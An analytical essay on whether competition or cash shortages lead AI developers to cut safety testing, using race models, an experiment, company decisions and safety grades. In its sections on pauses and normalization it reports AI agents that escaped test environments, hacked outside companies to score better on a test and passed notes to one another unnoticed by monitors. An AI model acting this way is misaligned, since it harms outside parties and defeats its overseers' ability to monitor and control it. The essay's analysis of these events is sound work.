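Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, and holds back a new model for 14 days of extra testing. If it loses 10% of its daily sales during the delay, the delay costs about $192 million. The testers and their computers might cost another $2 million. In the precaution inequality described earlier, c is then $194 million instead of $2 million. If the tests lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point, they pay for themselves only if the accident would cost the developer more than $19.4 billion. Without the delay cost, the threshold would be $200 million.

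Each day of delay costs a developer more as its revenue grows. The $192 million probably overstates the lost profit, because serving fewer customers costs less and some people will buy later. But it leaves out customers who switch to a rival during those two weeks and never come back. Fewer would switch if the rival were waiting too, so the cost of testing depends partly on what competitors do.

Competition can also encourage safety. Trout points out that safety spending is hard to separate from improvements in quality, and expects developers in fierce competition to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. But Trout argues that leading developers neglect the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes.

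### A model of early release

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of a race between AI developers. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams or more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when the teams know more about each other.

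Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask when two firms will release an AI product too early. Each firm can release its product immediately, or test it in the first period and release it in the second. The product is unsafe with probability q. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period if its product is safe. If the product is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays L in compensation. When both firms sell, they split the profits and the liability.

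In the simplest version, tests are perfect and the two periods count equally. A firm that releases an untested product on its own can then expect to lose

Loss = qL − (1 − q)

The reward for going first comes later. An early firm with a safe product keeps a share k of the market, more than half, after its rival arrives. If b is the probability that both products are safe, going first is worth

Gain = b × (k − ½)

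If the rival waits, a firm releases early when Gain is greater than Loss. If the rival releases early, Gain only has to exceed half of Loss, because the two firms share the first-period losses.

Suppose the profit and the liability are each $1 billion, q is 55%, and b is 40%. Loss is then $550 million − $450 million, or $100 million. The table shows what a firm gains or loses by releasing early instead of waiting.

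| Share the first firm keeps | Gain from going first | If the rival waits | If the rival releases early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $40m | −$60m | −$10m | Both wait |
| 70% | $80m | −$20m | +$30m | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | $120m | +$20m | +$70m | Both release |

In the bottom row, each firm does better by releasing early, no matter what its rival does. But if both release early, neither gets ahead, and each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had waited. In the middle row, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this fear of missing out.

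The firms could avoid this by agreeing to wait, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of legal action may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety.

A race is also more likely when the two products are similar. If their risks were unrelated, both would be safe only about 20% of the time, and the gain in the bottom row would fall to about $61 million. Both firms waiting would again be a possible outcome. Leading AI models use similar methods, so their risks are probably related.

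Higher liability has the opposite effect. At $1.3 billion, the expected loss from early release would be $265 million, and both firms would wait even in the bottom row. But higher liability deters firms only if they can pay it. A firm with $700 million to lose would expect to make $65 million from an untested release, so it would release early even without a rival.

### When each firm waits for the other

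Real tests miss some problems, and a firm can learn about its own product by watching what happens to a rival's. Suppose the two products are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance they are unsafe, that tests catch an unsafe product 80% of the time, and that the first firm keeps 60% of the market.

If one firm goes first, it expects to make $40 million. The other expects to make $160 million, because it enters only if the first firm's product proves safe. If both test and wait, each expects $92 million. The firms would make more in total if one of them went first, $200 million instead of $184 million, but neither wants to go first.

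Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. If an unsafe product would do enough harm to society, everyone else is better off when both firms wait, unless the second period matters much more than the first.

A larger first-mover advantage can reverse the result. If the first firm kept 90% of the market instead of 60%, both firms would release immediately. Even if better tests caught 90% of unsafe products, each firm would still release early, although together they would make $286 million by waiting and only $200 million by releasing early. But when liability equals profit, neither firm releases early once the chance of an unsafe product exceeds about 73%.

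The model leaves out several things that matter for real developers. The two firms are identical, so neither starts out ahead or short of cash. They choose when to release but not how much to spend on safety. The model also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe product stops the harm, which would not be true of an AI system that had copied itself elsewhere.

### Races that last for years

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a longer race in which three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They go too fast because each wants to win the market and bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its own speed adds.

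Gan's model assumes that racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose that pace. The model therefore can't show how much real companies are rushing. In the model, a common rule on research, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

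The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the assumed level, would lower the risk to only 53.6% if the race continued.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed during the race. According to Gan's summary, they race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Restraint is also harder to sustain when the firms can hide their progress. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that information makes races more dangerous. A likely reason is that the teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once. Firms that keep adjusting their speed can reward each other's restraint only if they can see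 it.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

These models assume that companies calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without knowing what the other would do. A safe move took the player's company forward one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and nobody knew when it would end. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

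Only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of a player's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had made six unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of unsafe moves was 56% in both groups. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

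The rules may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that move carries a 10% risk of a setback if the maximum is 90%, and a 6.7% risk if the maximum is 60%. The player can expect about 99 points with the higher maximum and 103 with the lower, compared with 59 for a tie in which nobody takes a risk, so a small lead is worth taking in both groups.

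Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members made unsafe moves 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The groups also played at different times and differed in other ways, including nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

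The researchers' main predictions were not supported, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. If a player had just made a safe move, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one.

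The effect may be smaller than this. In the type of analysis registered in advance, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). That analysis gives each pair its own typical level of unsafe play, so it may hide some real copying, because strangers matched at random would become alike mainly by reacting to each other.

The researchers also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. Always playing unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy. The researchers chose these strategies after seeing the data, and the best-fitting version of the model included a lot of random behaviour. The model may explain the results, but it doesn't independently confirm them.

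### Did falling behind make players less safe?

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence for the copying result. When both players had just made safe moves, those who were further behind were more likely to play unsafe next. This effect was barely significant when the analysis adjusted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). The researchers had not registered this prediction in advance, and among several exploratory results, one at p = 0.048 could easily be due to chance.

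The effect also depended on what had just happened. These figures come from the specification most favourable to the title:

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 26% lower |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 7% lower |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 19% higher |
| Both unsafe | 23% higher |

The odds are not clearly lower in every row, as they would be if falling behind generally made people less safe. After making an unsafe move, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. Simpler analyses that estimate one effect for all four situations also show slightly more unsafe play among players who were ahead. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that players respond to a rival's unsafe move, but very little that falling behind makes them less safe.

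### From volunteers to companies

The experiment, in which the researchers controlled the incentives, suggests that one player's unsafe move can lead the other to make one too, even when they are strangers playing for a few pounds. But every participant had a rival, so it can't show that competition makes people act less safely than they would alone. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their results don't establish that one move caused the next.

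The experiment's rules differ from real AI development in two ways. A player who finished behind could not suffer a setback, so someone with no hope of catching up could play unsafe without risking one. A company in last place can still be sued for releasing a dangerous model. Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt people outside the company. Participants might have been more careful if their moves could have cost a stranger money.

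Companies also decide differently from individuals. A participant had two minutes per move and received £2 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to £5. A release decision may take months and involve engineers, lawyers and investors, some of whom can object. This could make companies more careful, or make it easier for everyone to assume that someone else has checked.

Replacing the volunteers with AI systems doesn't solve this problem. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to their rivals and to their position in the race. Some recalled the rules well but made mistakes tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Their choices sometimes changed when the researchers presented the same game differently.

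### Telling a race from a shortage of cash

A shortage of cash and a race should lead to different behaviour, depending on how rich a developer is and whether it is ahead.

| Developer | If a shortage of cash is the cause | If the race is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rich leader | Tests fully | Cuts testing if a rival is close, but can wait if its lead is wide |
| Poor leader | Cuts testing, even with a wide lead | Behaves like the rich leader |
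| Rich follower | Tests fully | Cuts testing if it could still catch up, but may otherwise wait and learn from the leader's release |
| Poor follower | Cuts testing | Behaves like the rich follower |

The predictions about a race assume that a developer rushes most when a few weeks could change who is ahead. This goes somewhat beyond the formal models, since the firms in Choi and colleagues' model start level, and the experiment provides only weak evidence on the effect of position.

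If a poor developer is behind but could still catch up, both the cash account and the race account predict that it will cut testing, so a cut reveals little about the cause. A poor developer with a wide lead better tests the cash account, and a rich one with a close rival better tests the race account. But a rich developer might also cut testing because shareholders press it to meet earnings forecasts. Researchers could distinguish this pressure from a race by checking whether the developer rushes before a rival's release or before reporting its own financial results.

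A shortage of money and pressure to release first would also likely lead developers to cut different tests. A developer short of cash would likely drop expensive tests, even quick ones, while a rich developer in a race would likely drop slow tests, even cheap ones. The rich developer might hire more testers and run many tests at once, yet refuse to wait another two weeks. Its safety budget could then grow even as it skipped slow tests.

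When AI developers are racing each other, more money could make things worse, although it would help if a shortage of cash were the only problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on how many firms are competing.

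## What AI developers did under financial and competitive pressure

AI developers have no equivalent of the nursing homes' payroll records, so the evidence on them comes from individual decisions that became public. Critics tend to collect examples of safety cutbacks and companies advertise examples of their caution, so relying on either set alone would mislead.

| Date | Decision | The company's finances at the time |
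|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety documentation | Its parent earned $34.5 billion that quarter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reportedly gives some testers only days | Losing money, but had just announced a $40 billion funding round |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone if necessary | Had just raised $30 billion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter |
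| September 2026 | OpenAI rules out a stock-market listing in 2026 | Same quarter |
| September to October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | Same quarter |
| October 2026 | Anthropic suspends live internet access in its internal evaluations | Adjusted operating margin of 11% in the previous quarter |
| October 2026 | Moonshot removes cyberattack material from a model's training data | No comparable figures |

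### Cutbacks

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

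Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but they check for dangers that someone has already thought of. A capability that takes two months to find is more likely to be unexpected. A shortage of cash probably doesn't explain the hurry, because OpenAI had announced its $40 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier. A well-funded developer in a close race would still be expected to drop slow tests.

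Google had even less need to save money. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. If so, it skipped no tests, but outsiders could not check the results until the card came out. Writing up finished tests costs very little, so the delay mainly let Google release the model sooner.

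In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition closely matches what race models predict for a rich leader.

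The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some cited what their competitors might do. In a comment published by the institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". But a company can weaken its pledge without testing its models less. Nobody has shown that Anthropic tested a particular model less because of the change, and the index gave it the highest grade of any company.

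Some safety staff have left in protest. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, quit that September. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he later joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. According to The State of AI, a news site, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

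These departures are much weaker evidence than the nursing homes' payroll records. Outsiders don't know how many experienced safety researchers leave these companies in a normal year, so they can't tell whether more are leaving under pressure. A company without a safety team would have no such departures, and the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People who leave one developer also don't always leave the field. For example, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly.

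### Caution that cost something

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that a developer losing a lot of money can still give up time for safety. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A research model then gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

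OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, and its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Wall Street Journal. The adjusted operating margin was −109%. Including $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, which the adjusted figure excludes, would bring the margin to about −135%.

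At that rate OpenAI lost about $118 million a day, or roughly $3 billion over the 25 days of the two pauses. It would have lost most of that money even without the pauses. They mainly hurt the company by delaying the start of its next models, and outsiders can't estimate the financial cost of that delay. The pauses had no obvious effect on sales. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue grew by around 50% from the previous quarter.

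OpenAI's pausing suggests that a shortage of money doesn't always make developers less careful. However, both pauses followed incidents. A company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers has good reason to fear lawsuits and lost customers, so it may become more careful for a while whatever its finances. A pause before anything had gone wrong would be better evidence of caution.

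The incidents also exposed gaps in the companies' own precautions. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing while running without the safety monitoring that covers public versions. Testers have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, but they can still monitor it. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, said models inside the companies often hadn't been through much safety testing. He called this a possible factor in some of the incidents but didn't say which ones.

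OpenAI's decision to delay its stock-market listing is harder to interpret. In September, Altman said 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because the company had a lot to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Market conditions were reportedly not the reason (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). But in June, he was reportedly considering a delay in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

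As of December 1, OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise money privately and had cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Safety may have been a real part of the decision to delay the IPO. But a company that wants a higher price and faces hesitant investors has a reason to wait anyway, so the delay is weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety.

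Anthropic's main precaution that autumn, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, was probably cheaper. The suspension followed unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites, some run by US government agencies, which the company reported on October 9 and describes in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Suspending access protects outsiders during testing, but it also makes tests less realistic, since customers use Claude on the live internet. That may make it harder to discover how a model will behave after release. Anthropic published its prospectus 17 days after the report, so it also had a commercial reason to avoid another incident.

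The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some performance to limit misuse. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%. The decision mattered more because Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, and a developer can't recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous. The sacrifice doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's position much. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the downloadable models on the index that Sebastian Raschka used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

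### Computing bills and shareholders

Anthropic has plenty of cash but has promised to spend far more than it has. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's prospectus, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. By late October the company had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion.

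Other reports make Anthropic look much poorer. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, reports that it lost $42 billion in 2025. Most of that can't have been money it spent, because Anthropic has used up only about $10 billion of its funding since it was founded. Mowshowitz explains that a later $80 billion loss came from the company's rising share price, which increased the accounting value of notes that convert into shares. The 2025 loss may have had a similar cause.

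Anthropic's future bills are a more serious source of pressure. The company has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power, or up to $750 billion including chip leases, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The smaller figure is about seven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic must pay much of this money no matter how little its customers buy, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services.

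These commitments resemble the rent a nursing home owes after its owner sells the building. They matter little while sales grow, but they can leave the company short of cash if sales fall. Anthropic's operating margin is 11%, so an 11% drop in revenue would wipe out its operating profit if its costs stayed the same. The company wrote in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but it also expects its growth to slow.

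Going public adds pressure from shareholders. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies filed confidentially in June to go public, within two weeks of publishing warnings about AI risk and releasing new models. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), though under the draft prospectus existing investors would sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By November 28 its value had fallen towards $1 trillion.

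Mills argues that companies with such high valuations have to keep releasing better models to justify them. Anthropic's governance should reduce that pressure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily replace managers they think spend too much on safety. But they can sell their shares, and if the share price falls, employees become poorer and Anthropic has a harder time raising money. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks Anthropic understates in the S-1 how much it would pay for safety.

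Some former allies have turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it wants AI companies to compete on safety and still holds to that aim. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people, so rapid growth can weaken a company's habits even when it isn't short of money.

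Leaders and staff at the AI companies also say they want to slow down. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both called for slower development in September. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This shows that insiders feel pressure to compete, but the belief that no company can slow down alone is also convenient for the companies, because it excuses each of them from slowing down first.

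### Do richer developers get better safety grades?

If a shortage of money made developers less careful, richer ones should get better safety grades. The Future of Life Institute's index graded nine companies on 37 indicators. DeepSeek is private and publishes no accounts, so the table roughly ranks only the other eight by how easily each company, or its owner, could pay for safety work. In the table, d is the difference between a company's financial rank and its safety rank.

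| Company | Finances | Financial rank | Safety score (out of 4.3) | Safety rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Owner earns very large profits | 1 | 2.01 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | Earns very large profits | 2 | 1.32 | 4 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 11% adjusted margin, $131 billion on hand | 3 | 2.66 | 1 | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Owner has a large retail business | 4 | 0.87 | 6 | 4 |
| xAI | Owner, SpaceX, raised about $75 billion in June | 5 | 0.65 | 7 | 4 |
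| OpenAI | −109% adjusted margin | 6 | 2.28 | 2 | 16 |
| Mistral | Much smaller, relies on investors | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | 1 |
| Z.ai | Much smaller, relies on investors | 8 | 0.88 | 5 | 9 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n companies the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

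The last column adds up to 46, so ρ = 1 − 276/504, or about 0.45. Richer developers tended to have better grades, but this could easily be chance. With eight companies, chance alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.74 or stronger, positive or negative, less than 5% of the time. A positive correlation that strong would require the last column to add up to 22 or less. With all nine companies, the threshold would still be about 0.70.

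The result also depends heavily on how one judges a company's finances. OpenAI ranks sixth because of its losses, but it has raised so much money that it could reasonably rank fourth, which would raise the correlation to 0.67. If Anthropic's accounting losses pushed it down to fifth, behind Alibaba and xAI, the correlation would drop to 0.19. Swapping Mistral and Z.ai, whose order is little more than a guess, would give 0.52, and none of these three correlations reaches 0.74.

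The lack of a significant result doesn't show that money is unimportant. Researchers would need about 40 companies to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.45, and fewer than 40 companies develop advanced AI.

Even a correlation of 0.9 would leave other explanations open, including differences in how much companies disclose. The institute sent every company a survey, and only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Those five also have the highest scores. If replying were unrelated to a company's score, that would happen by chance once in 126 times. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering may also improve a company's grade, because reviewers can only give credit for what they know about. Another ten indicators directly measure how much a company shares.

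Developers with more capable models may also score better because they have more dangers to test for. A company whose models can't yet help much with AI research has less reason to check for dangers in that area, so its more limited safety work may partly reflect weaker models. Capable models also attract customers, so capability could make a company richer and improve its safety grade even if money has no effect on safety.

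Public scrutiny and incidents also complicate the comparison. Lawyers and journalists read what a company publishes when it is about to go public, so it may write more about safety. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the July hacking and either company announced the precautions that followed. The figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins come from the third quarter and are several months newer than the grades.

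Following each company over time would avoid some of these problems, but there is little data so far. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, xAI fell from a D to an F, although it had gained a richer owner when SpaceX bought it in February. Meta, which was already rich, rose from a D to a D+, and OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C. These few changes don't fit a simple rule that money improves safety, but the grades come from a panel's judgement and a small change may mean little.

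OpenAI could provide better evidence in 2027. The full $20 billion it is now seeking would cover less than two quarters of operating losses at the recent rate, though operating losses aren't the same as cash spent. If investors stay reluctant and OpenAI shortens its model testing, while a richer rival with similar models does not, a shortage of cash would be a plausible reason. To make that comparison, researchers would need to know how long each company tests its models.

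### Normalization of deviance

Developers might also become less safe without deciding to save money or beat a rival. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies risk drifting towards disaster as NASA did before the *Challenger* space shuttle broke apart in 1986. Normalization of deviance means that an unsafe practice comes to seem normal because nothing terrible has happened yet.

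NASA's engineers had seen that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable. Under pressure from a late schedule, managers came to require proof that a launch was unsafe before stopping it, when they should have required proof that it was safe. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and managers overruled them.

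Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle, and past success gives false reassurance. Divisions within a large organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them. Outside overseers become too close to the companies they oversee, as when Boeing employees did much of the US aviation regulator's safety analysis of the 737 MAX. They find all four causes at AI companies, where the same organisation usually writes the safety rules, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model.

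People in a drifting organisation sincerely believe they are being careful, unlike managers who weigh a precaution against its cost. A cash shortage can add to the pressure but isn't necessary for drift, so the theory could explain why rich developers loosened their pledges too.

The evidence that drift leads to disaster is suggestive at best. Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had disasters, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations probably tolerate small deviations for decades without a disaster, and nobody writes reports about them. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in five industries, including aviation and health care, but this doesn't show that those dynamics usually lead to accidents.

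Some of what AI companies did fits the theory poorly. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge and argued for the change in public, which looks more like a deliberate choice than gradual drift. Altman's statement that OpenAI helped write the employees' petition also counts against the idea that warnings don't reach senior leaders. But that petition was about the whole industry, and a specific worry about one model may still not reach them. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before they hacked anyone. If staff saw the notes and got used to them, that would be normalization, but if nobody noticed, it was a monitoring failure, which needs a different remedy.

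The theory is also hard to disprove as it stands. Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still be drifting, so a company can't show that it has avoided drift by following its own rules. To test the theory, researchers would have to agree in advance on what evidence should count against it.

One possible test for drift is whether a company responds more weakly when the same kind of problem happens again. OpenAI's second pause was about three days shorter than its first but covered more of its work, and the company then ended live internet access for its most advanced training. This counts against drift in this case, at least for now.

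Another way to test the theory would be for a company to write down which test results would stop a release, so that outsiders could check whether it moves the limit once a model comes close. Limits that stayed in place for several generations of models would be evidence against the theory. The reviewers for the safety index thought the companies' promises to pause had already become a "moving goalpost", but the companies made those promises under competition, which would also give them a reason to move the limits.

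The timing of rule changes could help show whether financial pressure or normalization is behind them. If a developer loosened its rules after a failed funding round and tightened them when new money arrived, its finances would explain the changes better. Normalization predicts that rich and poor companies alike loosen their rules while nothing goes wrong, and tighten them only after an accident. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their rules since the hacking incidents of July 2026. If they keep those restrictions through a long period without another incident, while their rivals are still racing, that would count strongly against normalization.

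## Rules that fix staffing, inspection and disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their own rules after the hacking incidents, and they can loosen them again if the restrictions become expensive. Governments can instead create buffers, which are rules or arrangements intended to keep safety spending from falling when money is short. The simplest buffers require an organisation to do something regardless of its finances, such as employ a minimum number of nurses, let in an inspector or publish its results.

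These rules make skipping a precaution more expensive, because the organisation risks a penalty. But they don't supply any money, so λ, the extra cost of spending a dollar when cash is scarce, stays as high as before. A nursing home that has run out of cash may break the rule, or obey it and cut spending on something the rule doesn't cover.

### Minimum staffing in nursing homes

Many American states require nursing homes to provide a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, counted six states that require at least 3.5 hours, 29 that require less and 15 that have no minimum.

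In *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*, Matsudaira (2014) compared nursing homes that had to hire different numbers of staff to meet a new state minimum staffing level. Homes already above the minimum didn't have to hire anyone. If more staff meant better care, the homes that had to hire the most should have improved the most. Nursing assistants' hours rose by 10% on average, and by up to 30% at some homes, but Matsudaira found no effect on residents' health or on overall quality.

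*Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) found better results in California and Ohio, where nursing hours per resident rose by 5%, inspectors cited fewer severe violations, and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved. However, the rules counted an hour of a nursing assistant's work the same as an hour of a registered nurse's and left out indirect care staff, such as housekeepers, so homes shifted towards assistants and employed fewer indirect care staff.

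A nursing home can meet a minimum of this kind without spending more by replacing some registered nurse hours with assistant hours. Suppose a registered nurse costs $45 an hour, an assistant costs $20, and a home needs 20 more nursing hours a day. Cutting 16 registered nurse hours saves $720, which pays for 36 assistant hours, so total hours rise by 20 and the wage bill stays the same. This is most tempting for a home that is short of cash.

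The swap probably harms residents. *Revisiting the relationship between nurse staffing and quality of care* (Lin, 2014) used changes to minimum staffing rules in eight states and found that registered nurses greatly improved care, but found no evidence that assistants did. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?* examined national data from 1996 to 2005 and found that quality rose by 25% when states raised the minimum for licensed nurses (registered and practical) by half an hour. Minimums for direct-care staff in general had no significant effect, possibly because homes found ways around them.

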